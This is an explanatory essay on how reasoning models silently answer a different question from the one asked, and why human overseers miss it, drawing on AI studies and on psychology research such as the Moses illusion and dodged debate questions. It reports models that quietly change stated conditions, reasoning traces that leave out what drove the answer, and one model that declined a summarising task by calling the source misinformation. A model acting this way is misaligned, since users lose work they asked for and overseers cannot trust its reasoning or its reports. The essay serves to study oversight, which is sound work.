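A model's hidden reasoning trace might show that it changed the problem, even when its reply doesn't mention the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the original puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces another pair every month once it has matured, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The altered version begins with a "permanently infertile" pair, so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be "temporarily infertile", and gave the original sequence. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly.

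Anyone who reached that part of the trace would see the stated condition next to its replacement. But the trace also includes a reason for the change, which an overseer might find convincing. People make mistakes when they write questions, and the model's guess about what they meant will sometimes be right.

Jang and colleagues sorted such traces into three patterns. Sometimes the model tries one interpretation after another and drifts from the plain one. Sometimes it assumes the question contains a typo or a translation error. One model, for example, discounted the explicit statement that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi. Sometimes it attends to only part of the instructions.

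A model can switch to a different problem late in its reasoning. Jang and colleagues had an AI judge read the first 15 paragraphs of each trace and decide whether any of it resembled a step in the correct solution. For Qwen3-32B on the altered puzzles, 96% of traces passed, but only 38% of those ended in the right answer. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the later parts increasingly resembled the solution to the original, familiar problem. An overseer who reads only the opening might therefore see the model working on the right problem and miss the switch. The judge's test was loose, though, and it didn't record whether the model announced the switch.

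Turning on extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these puzzles from 68% to 37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 73% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% with or without it. These are early 2025 models, and later ones have replaced them.

The mathematical half of the test also has some wrong answer keys. One published sample asks for every real number x that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key lists 3 and −1, but at −1 the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. A model that correctly answers "3" would lose the mark.

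Newer models still change problems, though the best ones seem to do it less. The strongest evidence of improvement is that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all the impossible problems in Yang and Wang's main set, although Opus 5.5 missed two of the 20 simpler ones and GPT-6-Astra missed four.

In a more recent case, from early 2026, mathematicians gave ten unpublished questions from their own research to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, in a test called First Proof. One question concerned a special "interpolation" version of certain polynomials. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) reports that in some answers the models replaced these with the ordinary version without saying so, and so solved a known problem instead of the new one. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built two automatic checks for AI proofs, one for invented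 citations and one for unsupported premises, but report that neither can detect this kind of switch.

### What traces leave out

Researchers often test whether traces are faithful by asking a model the same question with and without a hint towards some answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes such an experiment from 2025, in which the traces presented a route to the answer but did not reliably mention the hint that had determined it.

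Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which leading models produced reasoning for answering "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", although the two answers contradict each other. Its own tests also found traces that left out important parts of the model's decision.

These experiments concern what pushed a model towards an answer. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying misframing. They asked models to summarize documents, some of which made claims the models would regard as false. The task was to report what the document claims, true or not. A model that corrects the claim in its summary has instead answered the question of what is true.

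They then asked the models to reason before summarizing, and classified the traces of three of them:

- GPT-4o's most common failure was silent. The trace discussed the structure or style of the summary and never raised the question of whether the claim was true.
- In 65% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report its claim.
- DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in both its reasoning and its summary 81% of the time.

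The silent traces are harder for an overseer, since readers often fail to notice what an explanation omits. Claude reveals the substitution in its traces but also justifies it. Zahraei and colleagues consider this pattern the most dangerous in practice, because the reasoning looks responsible even though the model has stopped doing the task. Some readers may recognize the misframed answer from such a trace, while others may find the justification convincing.

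Asking the models to reason first did not keep them on task either. Llama-3.1-70B summarized 70% of the conflicting documents faithfully when asked directly, and 54% when asked to reason first. These traces came from a prompt to think step by step, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current reasoning models.

Traces are more dependable when a model needs them to reach its answer. Amii also describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut off or altered part of a trace and let the model continue. Accuracy fell sharply on difficult questions but barely changed on easy ones, even when they removed the whole trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews the evidence and likewise notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it.

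Models write traces that look like working even for easy questions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a medical example in which Claude Opus wrote two steps and GPT-5.4 wrote five, and removing a step did not change the answer. This means a model may not have reached its answer through the steps it wrote. The steps aren't necessarily false, since the model may be able to reach the same conclusion again without them. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) similarly reports that nine open-weight models often settled on an answer internally, then kept writing as if they were still working it out.

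This is only limited comfort for misframed answers. A model may need to write down a long calculation, but it often doesn't need to write anything to choose between two readings of a word. It can take "complete" in the strong sense, or read "at most" as "at least", without mentioning the alternative. It may then faithfully report every later step.

Those later steps can still reveal how the model read the question. In the coin example, the model subtracts the sequences with no heads and with one head, which makes sense only if it is counting sequences with two or more heads. Even if the trace never states the misreading, an overseer can work it out by asking what question this calculation would answer. That takes more effort than reading a plain admission like Fable 5.1's.

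## Listeners who did not notice that a speaker had answered another question

People listening to each other also have to work out which question an answer addresses. Politicians sometimes avoid an awkward question by answering a different one. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) tested when listeners notice this.

In each of Rogers and Norton's four experiments, people watched or heard a mock political debate. The first speaker answered a question about education. The second speaker always gave the same speech about the cost of health care, which opened with "I am glad you asked me about this". The question before that speech was about health care for some listeners and illegal drugs for others. Afterwards, listeners had to pick the topic of the second speaker's question from four options: education, health care, the drug problem and the War on Terror. If listeners who had heard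 the drug question picked the drug problem, the researchers took this as a sign that they had noticed the dodge.

The mismatch was easy to see for people who looked for it. When 48 other people read the speech and chose the question that best fitted it, 94% chose health care.

The table shows how many listeners picked the right question.

| Experiment and condition | Speaker answered the question | Speaker answered a similar question |
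|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no special instruction | 88% | 39% |
| Study 1, instruction to judge the speaker | 78% | 25% |
| Study 1, instruction to check relevance | about 89% | 69% |
| Study 2 | 82% | 54% |
| Study 3 | 84% | 67% |
| Study 4, question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
| Study 4, question on screen | 95% | 88% |

(The 89% is worked out from the group sizes and the overall total.)

### Judging the speaker instead of the answer

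Study 1 had 333 participants. When the speaker had answered the question, 85% recalled it, compared with 45% when the speaker had answered a similar one. Most of the people who were wrong made the same mistake: 40% of those who heard the dodge wrongly inferred from the answer that the question had been about health care.

Recall depended heavily on the listeners' instructions. Among those who heard the dodge, only 25% of listeners told to pay attention to whether they liked the speakers recalled the drug question, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Of those told to check whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% recalled it. The second instruction doesn't seem to have just made people suspicious, because listeners who heard a relevant answer still recalled the question about as well as anyone.

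Rogers and Norton explain the failures using the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in conversation assume each other's remarks are relevant, so listeners don't normally check. They add that attention is limited, and that people who meet someone new automatically start judging whether they like and trust that person. This leaves little attention for comparing the answer with the question.

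The second step has weaker support. Rogers and Norton infer that listeners judge the speaker by default because the group with no special instruction did about as badly as the group told to judge the speaker. The figures were 39% and 25%. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of about 50 people are too small to establish that the two conditions were equivalent. Rogers and Norton say that the causal path needs confirming, and suggest that the speech might also change people's memory of the question.

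### Obvious dodges and halting answers

In Study 2, 243 people listened to an audio version in a computer lab. Rogers and Norton added a much less similar question, about the War on Terror. When the speaker answered it with the health care speech, 70% of listeners recalled the question, compared with 54% for the drug question.

Listeners also rated the speaker's honesty and ability, and how much they liked and trusted him, from 1 to 6. His ratings averaged 3.46 when he answered the question and 3.28 when he dodged the drug question, a difference too small to be statistically significant. They were clearly lower, averaging 2.75, only when he dodged the question about terrorism, which was the obvious dodge.

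The ratings also cast some doubt on recall as a measure of whether listeners noticed the dodge. Among listeners who heard the terrorism question, those who remembered it tended to rate the speaker lower (a correlation of −0.49). Remembering the drug question was almost unrelated to the ratings (0.08). Some listeners who heard the drug question may have remembered it without noticing that the speech didn't answer it. If so, the recall figures overstate how many people noticed the dodge.

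Study 3 (275 people) added a version in which the speaker answered the health care question with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Listeners rated him 2.78 on average for this halting but relevant answer, 3.24 for a fluent answer to the wrong question and 3.31 for a fluent answer to the right one. They penalized poor delivery more than answering another question. The hesitations didn't affect recall, which was 84% for both relevant answers. No one heard a halting answer to the wrong question, so the study can't show whether fluency helps to hide a dodge.

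The size of the recall effect also varied between studies. Study 3 used the same video as Study 1, but 67% of listeners recalled the drug question, compared with 39% of the uninstructed group in Study 1.

### Keeping the question on screen

In Study 4, with 288 participants, Rogers and Norton tested a remedy that some broadcasters use. For half the listeners, the text of each question stayed on screen during the answer and disappeared before the memory test. Among people who heard the dodge, recall of the drug question was 88% with the text and 39% without it.

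Rogers and Norton think that the text drew attention to whether the answer was relevant. A simpler explanation is that people remember a question better when it stays in front of them throughout a speech, whether or not they compare it with what they are hearing. Rogers and Norton report no ratings of the speaker in Study 4 and didn't ask listeners whether he had answered the question, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

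The difference matters for AI answers because an overseer often already has the question in view. If the text mainly helps overseers remember the question, they could still fail to compare the answer with it.

### The Moses illusion

Research on a related mistake shows that people can miss a wrong detail in a question they are reading. A well-known trick question asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answer "two", even though they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

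T. D. Erickson and M. E. Mattson first demonstrated the Moses illusion in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if they were correctly worded, even though they knew the relevant facts. Turning the question into a true-or-false statement that began with "Moses" lowered the rate to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

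As with the dodges, people miss a substitute more often when it is closely related to the original. A table of earlier studies in Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) includes a Dutch experiment in which readers missed 29% of closely related substitutes and 16% of more distant ones.

The leading explanation is *partial matching*. A reader compares the question with what they remember and accepts it if enough of it fits. Moses and Noah are both biblical figures with stories about water, so "Moses" fits well enough. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, review the evidence against three other explanations:

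- **Readers notice the error but politely ignore it.** In that case, spotting errors should be easier than overlooking them. Participants found it harder.
- **Readers skip the wrong word.** If anything, they spent longer on it when they missed the error.
- **Readers can't recall the relevant fact in time.** Studying the facts beforehand made people faster and more accurate on sound questions, but no better at spotting distorted ones.

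Partial matching is usually useful because people rarely phrase a question exactly as the listener has stored the information, which also makes it hard to switch off. Speckmann and Unkelbach put the option "This question can't be answered in this form" under every question, and people still missed about half of the distorted ones. They then offered students up to €12 for correct answers, minus deductions for wrong ones. Across two experiments, the students with the most to gain missed an average of 7.8 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for students without the incentive. The number of correct answers hardly changed, because the paid students mostly chose "don't know" more often.

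More time helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave people five seconds to answer a question while remembering a visual pattern, then showed them the question again with no time limit. Participants caught 20% of the distorted questions at first and 36% on the second look. In a stricter version of the experiment, the figures were 13% and 34%. Even with unlimited time and the question in front of them, people missed nearly two-thirds of the errors.

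People who missed a distortion still had some sense that something was wrong. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in their quick answers at 72% on average, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions. An overseer's slight doubt might therefore be worth following up. But the questions that fooled the most people also caused the least doubt, so this signal is weakest for the questions most likely to fool an overseer.

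### Noticing more, or just rejecting more

A remedy for the Moses illusion may make people warier without making them better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones. Kamas and colleagues checked for this with A′, a measure of discrimination similar to d′ that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance.

In two experiments, the critical word was printed in capitals, as in "How many animals of each kind did MOSES take on the Ark?" On average, the share of distortions that people missed fell from 34% to 25%. People also got slightly better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones, with discrimination scores rising from 0.79 to 0.83 in one experiment and from 0.83 to 0.86 in the other. But part of the drop in missed distortions came from people being more willing to call any question distorted.

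In another experiment, one group looked for distortions without having to answer the questions. Kamas and colleagues conclude that this changed people's bias but not their discrimination. That may be too strong, because A′ was 0.83 for this group and 0.79 for the group that also answered, a gap about as large as the one from capitals. The experiment compared two separate groups of about 26 students, so it could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

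Drawing attention to what distinguishes the two terms worked better. Before the question about the Ark, some participants answered "What sea did Moses part?", which brings to mind something true of Moses but not of Noah. After questions of this kind, participants missed 30% of distortions, compared with 41% or 42% after other questions. They became better at telling distorted questions from undistorted ones, with no significant change in their overall tendency to call a question distorted.

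Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that a hard-to-read font reduced the share of people who answered "two" from 88% to 53%, but reduced correct answers to a sound question about Switzerland by the same amount, also from 88%. They argue that easy-to-read text feels familiar, so people trust the first answer that comes to mind. The experiment had only 32 participants, so the exact figures mean little. A second experiment with 60 people found smaller differences in the same directions.

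### What should carry over to AI answers

Listeners and readers both missed close substitutes more often than distant ones. This effect seems the most likely to carry over to people overseeing AI, because many misframed answers involve close substitutes. An overseer would notice if a model answered a question about coins with an essay on health care, but is much less likely to notice if it answered for "at least two heads" instead of "at most two heads", or used the strong sense of "complete" instead of the weak one.

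Forgetting the question should usually matter less with a chatbot, because users have typically written the question themselves and can scroll up to it. But it could matter more when an agent reports back after hours of work, or when a reviewer receives the answer without the original request.

The Moses illusion is more worrying because it occurs with the text in view. An overseer's task is slightly different, though, because those readers missed a conflict between a question and their general knowledge, while an overseer has to notice one between a question and a reply. Partial matching could plausibly cause both failures, but these experiments tested only the first. Specialists may also do better in their own field, since research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite found that expertise weakens the illusion.

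It is less clear whether people and AI judges assessing an AI's answer would be distracted in the same way. A user may not care whether they like a chatbot, and an AI judge has no habit of judging new acquaintances, though fluent wording may still sway it. But an overseer who checks a derivation line by line might miss a misframed answer because they are attending to the steps rather than to relevance. Rogers and Norton didn't test this kind of distraction. Their listeners were also onlookers, and someone who needs the answer has more reason to check it.

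None of these experiments compared an answer alone with the same answer plus its reasoning. Every listener in the debate studies heard the whole speech, which was the only thing that could reveal the dodge. The results show that people can fail to notice when a speaker answers a different question, but not that hearing less would have helped them notice.

Keeping the question visible is still easy and sensible, provided the display uses the question's exact wording. Rogers and Norton warn that broadcasters' captions are often as vague as "the economy", which might help a speaker whose answer fits the caption but not the question. A chatbot's own summary of a request could be worse, because it may repeat the chatbot's misreading.

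An overseer could also read the answer first, write down what question it answers, and only then look at the original question. In the study, 94% of listeners matched the speech to health care, which suggests that people can tell what question an answer addresses, at least when the choices are four very different topics. Rogers and Norton didn't test this method as a safeguard.

Displaying the question won't help when the written question is itself wrong, as it was for Erdős problem 75. The overseer then has to rely on their memory of what they meant, and reading a distorted version can affect memory. In an unpublished experiment that Kamas and colleagues describe, people later answered questions such as "Who took the animals on the Ark?" They gave the wrong name 13.8% of the time if they had earlier read the distorted question, and 2.7% if they had read the correct one. Someone who reads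 a long answer to a slightly different problem might likewise come to remember that problem as the one they meant.

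## Earlier decision aids: when explanations raised overreliance and when they reduced it

Unlike the debate studies, experiments on AI decision aids have compared an answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation. A decision aid recommends an answer, such as whether to grant a loan, and a person makes the final choice. Several experiments found that people followed bad recommendations more often when an explanation came with them, although researchers had hoped that explanations would help people spot such recommendations. Much of the worry about visible AI reasoning goes back to these results, but later work found conditions in which explanations do help.

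### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, people decided whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered multiple-choice logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

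In earlier experiments the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised, so anyone who followed it blindly did well. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. It was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's recommendation and its percentage confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words in a review that best supported the AI's answer, or gave a short argument for its answer to an LSAT question.

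No software could yet write reasonable arguments for LSAT answers, so one of the researchers wrote them. For right answers, they shortened the explanation in a test-preparation book to one or two sentences. For wrong answers, they made up an argument of similar tone and length. These arguments were much like post hoc explanations from a modern language model, which can be worded as confidently for a wrong answer as for a right one.

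The recommendations themselves helped. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was higher than the AI's own 84%. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores on any task compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A review has only two possible answers, so lower accuracy when the AI was wrong means people accepted more of its wrong answers. The explanations seem to have made people more likely to accept the AI's answers whether right or wrong (acceptance bias), with little change in how well they told right answers from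 wrong ones (discrimination).

The book reviews showed the opposite effect when the AI was wrong. Participants were 5% more accurate when they saw an explanation than when they saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were easier to see there, since most people got those reviews right without help. Participants also found out after each review whether their answer was correct, so they could learn to distrust the AI. But the AI was wrong on only eight reviews in each set and seven LSAT questions, so the difference between tasks may depend on a few items.

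Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. When Bansal and colleagues read a sample of participants' accounts, 42% mentioned using an explanation, but only 5% mentioned using it to judge the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to read faster.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzed the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this only slightly worsened their performance. Making them less willing to follow the AI in general would therefore have helped little. To improve much, they presumably needed to get better at telling which recommendations to follow.

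### Mazes, where checking can be cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because checking one, such as an argument about an LSAT question, took about as much effort as doing the task. They chose mazes for their study because checking an explanation could be far easier than solving the maze.

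Each maze had four exits, only one of which was the true way out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the mistake. A third group got the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves.

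| Comparison | Reduction in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no path, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of no path, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of no path, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| The same comparison in a later experiment with bonuses | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| Highlighted path instead of path in words, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
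| Highlighted path instead of path in words, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates come from a statistical model and are probably in log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, 1.74 means that highlighting the path divided the odds of accepting a wrong exit by about 5.7. In a hypothetical case, someone who accepted 60% of the wrong exits without the highlighting would accept about 21% with it.

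The highlighted path clearly helped only in the hard mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided. Describing the path in words made no difference compared with showing only the suggested exit. This is some evidence that an explanation does not always increase trust just by being present.

In a small follow-up with hard mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Overreliance can apparently disappear when the display makes the error obvious.

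Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results with a cost-benefit model, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They describe it in words, but a simple version would be to check whenever:

chance the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × value of avoiding the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose that following a highlighted path takes ten seconds and always leads to the right answer (both assumptions are invented). The participants earned about $12 an hour, so ten seconds was worth 3.3 cents. The AI was wrong one time in five, so checking its answer this way would earn an average of 0.2 cents with the one-cent bonus and 10 cents with the 50-cent bonus, making it worth the time only with the larger bonus. People don't do this calculation, but they did accept fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger.

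In a final experiment, people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's path. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for one described in words. People seem to have valued the explanations for saving them effort.

It is less clear how far the model applies outside mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews in the Bansal experiment were too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the LSAT arguments were too hard to follow, but they didn't test this. Their own first attempt used questions about Wikipedia passages, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. It showed no large effect, and they stopped it early. They think people could easily skim even the longer passages.

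### What an explanation lets people verify

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the Bansal experiment, argue more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A proposed path through a maze, for example, can be checked in one pass, even though finding one can take a long search. Highlighted words in a review, by contrast, indicate why the AI called the review positive, but the reader still has to read the rest to know whether it is.

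Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification.

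One of Fok and Weld's examples comes close to a misframed answer. An AI is asked which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route from the start, and it names an exit and draws a route to it. Anyone can confirm that the route crosses no walls, but this shows only that the exit can be reached. Fok and Weld predicted, without testing it, that this explanation would not help but that showing the shortest route to each exit would.

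A reasoning trace can leave the same gap. In the coin example, the steps make it easy to verify that 26 of the 32 sequences have at least two heads, but they don't establish that the teacher wanted "at least". If the trace restates the question, the overseer can compare the two short phrases in a few seconds, without doing any mathematics. This takes longer when the trace is long, because the overseer has to find the restatement first.

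The decision aids in these experiments had fixed tasks, such as labelling a review, so users had little reason to check whether the AI was working on the right question. Someone who brings the same habits to a language model may check the steps in its reasoning but not whether it answered the question they asked.

Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, ten because of a faulty step and ten because the model answered a different question (invented numbers). An overseer who checks every step perfectly will reject the first ten and accept the other 90, ten of which are wrong. The share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 11%. But an overseer who thinks of errors only as faulty steps will believe that all 90 are right and so, on the cost-benefit model, will have no reason to look further.

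Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. A valid proof is valid even if the model found the result another way. A restatement of the question needs more care, because a model can restate the question correctly and still solve a different problem later in the trace, as in the puzzles Jang and colleagues altered.

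### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip checking because it takes effort, a designer can make it harder to skip. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call *cognitive forcing functions*. In one, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately or had no AI help.

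The 199 participants looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

The AI's mistakes partly resembled misframed answers. It failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates, so it suggested replacing the next-highest ingredient and gave carbohydrate and flavour figures for that swap. The display listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, so people could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photo. The table covers the questions the AI got wrong.

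| Outcome | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best swap overall | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Chose the AI's wrong swap overall | – | 30% | 26% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient, but not on the whole swap. Even with forcing, people did worse on these questions than people without an AI. Every group with an AI also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the suggestion.

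Across all the questions, forcing brought no significant gain. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, so they must have lost ground when the AI was right. Working back from these averages, they agreed with about 67% of the right suggestions, compared with 72% without forcing. That puts d′ at roughly 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without, and acceptance bias at roughly 0.2 and 0.5. On this rough calculation, forcing made people better at telling good suggestions from bad ones as well as less willing to accept either. (Some people in the button group may have agreed with the AI without ever seeing its suggestion.)

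People rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who gave a design higher ratings for trust and preference tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore pick one that lets more errors through.

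The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who chose the best swap despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, a change that was not statistically significant. Both groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on execution plans, which are closer to a reasoning trace. Some AI tools now show users the steps they will take, partly so that users can see how the tool has interpreted their request. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a step. Another had to say what would happen if a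 key step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

The experiment gives little reason yet to rely on the question about assumptions, though it seems well suited to exposing a misframed answer. People who answered it missed the fewest errors, but their advantage was significant only over the group that imagined a changed step, not over the group with no extra question. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question.

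Forcing may also backfire in some settings. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which forcing made people defer to AI more.

### Later reviews and experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled results from 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Compared with AI advice alone, advice with an explanation improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people without them. The improvement was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05 in those with a low risk, a result consistent with no effect. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

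An average effect near zero is what the Bansal pattern would produce, because gains on right advice can cancel losses on wrong advice. Studies that measured reliance directly have given mixed results:

- Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to decide on loan applications. Those who saw the AI's forecast of the profit or loss from each option followed its advice more often, especially when it was wrong. This was a pilot study.
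- Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations based on the features behind a prediction increased overreliance, while explanations based on similar examples led to better decisions.
- *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports no benefit from either type, or from both together, on any measure of reliance.

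Most of these explanations were highlighted words, importance scores or similar cases, which look little like a language model's written reasoning. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a test with a closer match, in which people got an AI's recommendation along with analyses written by a language model. The analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance on the AI, whether shown all at once or one at a time.

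## Hiring advice from a model known to lack a key fact

Unlike users of the older decision aids, participants in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) had good reason to wonder whether the AI was working on the right problem. The model gave hiring advice based on two facts about each candidate, but the right decision depended on three. Participants knew the third fact, and the researchers told them that the model didn't have it.

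This is probably the closest any experiment has come to giving participants a misframed answer. The model's advice is in effect about whether to hire someone with this education and experience, but participants have to decide whether to hire this particular person.

### Two ratings out of three

The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before they collected data, and recruited 752 people online. Each participant played a hiring manager and judged 40 candidates, who had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Personality fit, which the model never saw, stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. Participants saw only education and experience for the first 20 candidates, and all three ratings for the other 20.

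Participants had to infer the company's hiring rule from ten past decisions. The model had the same ten, again without personality fit. Behind the scenes, the right answers came from a formula:

score = constant + 1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

chance of a hire = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Personality fit has the largest weight, so the model lacked the most important of the three facts. To illustrate the possible effect, this example uses an invented constant that gives a candidate rated 3 on everything an even chance. The score is then the weighted sum of each rating's difference from 3, with ratings below 3 counting as negative.

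Now take an invented candidate with a 4 for education, a 4 for experience and a 1 for personality fit:

- **Without the third rating:** education adds 1 and experience adds 1.2. If the model assumes an average personality fit, the score is 2.2 and the chance of a hire is 90%.
- **With the third rating:** personality fit subtracts 3, so the score is −0.8 and the chance is 31%.

Given only two of the three ratings, the model should recommend hiring this candidate, and its reasoning would be sound based on those two. The participant should overrule the recommendation after seeing all three.

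Chen, Gao and Liang chose the weights so that the model would do better than people when both had two ratings, but worse than people who had all three. People therefore had good reason to rely on the model for the first 20 candidates and less so for the rest.

Participants made two decisions about each candidate, one before seeing the model's recommendation and one after. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, so they had a reason to take both seriously. They never found out which decisions were correct, so they couldn't learn over time how much to trust the model.

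### Three displays

Everyone saw whether the model recommended hiring. One group of 250 otherwise saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group of 250 also saw brief reasoning, and a third group of 252 saw extensive reasoning. The text appeared word by word, as it does in many chatbots.

In one published example, the candidate has a 1 for education and a 3 for experience, and the model recommends against hiring. The brief reasoning (about 60 words) is that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. The extensive reasoning (about 175 words) adds two arguments: the company had hired someone with so little education only when they had the highest rating for experience, and this candidate resembles others it had rejected.

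The researchers used a prompt to have the original reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewritten for both versions, so neither text is a raw reasoning trace. For the extensive version, they requested three reasons that supported the final decision, told as if the model were still working things out. For the brief version, they requested a single line of reasoning with a clear conclusion and prohibited endings such as "difficult to decide".

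Chen, Gao and Liang argue for showing reasoning because it naturally contains self-checks and signs of doubt, which might warn a reader. But their prompts would have removed much of that. The resulting text has the form of a reasoning summary but works much like a post hoc explanation, since it presents only the case for an answer already chosen. A summary that kept the model's doubts might have affected people differently.

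The ten past decisions in the published prompt gave reason for doubt. They include two candidates with identical ratings for education and experience, one hired and one rejected, and those two ratings can't explain the difference. The extensive example cites a rejected candidate and then mentions that the company hired someone with the same level of education and less experience, but it treats this as one more profile that the new candidate doesn't fit.

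### More agreement and a smaller gain

| Result | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, two ratings known | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
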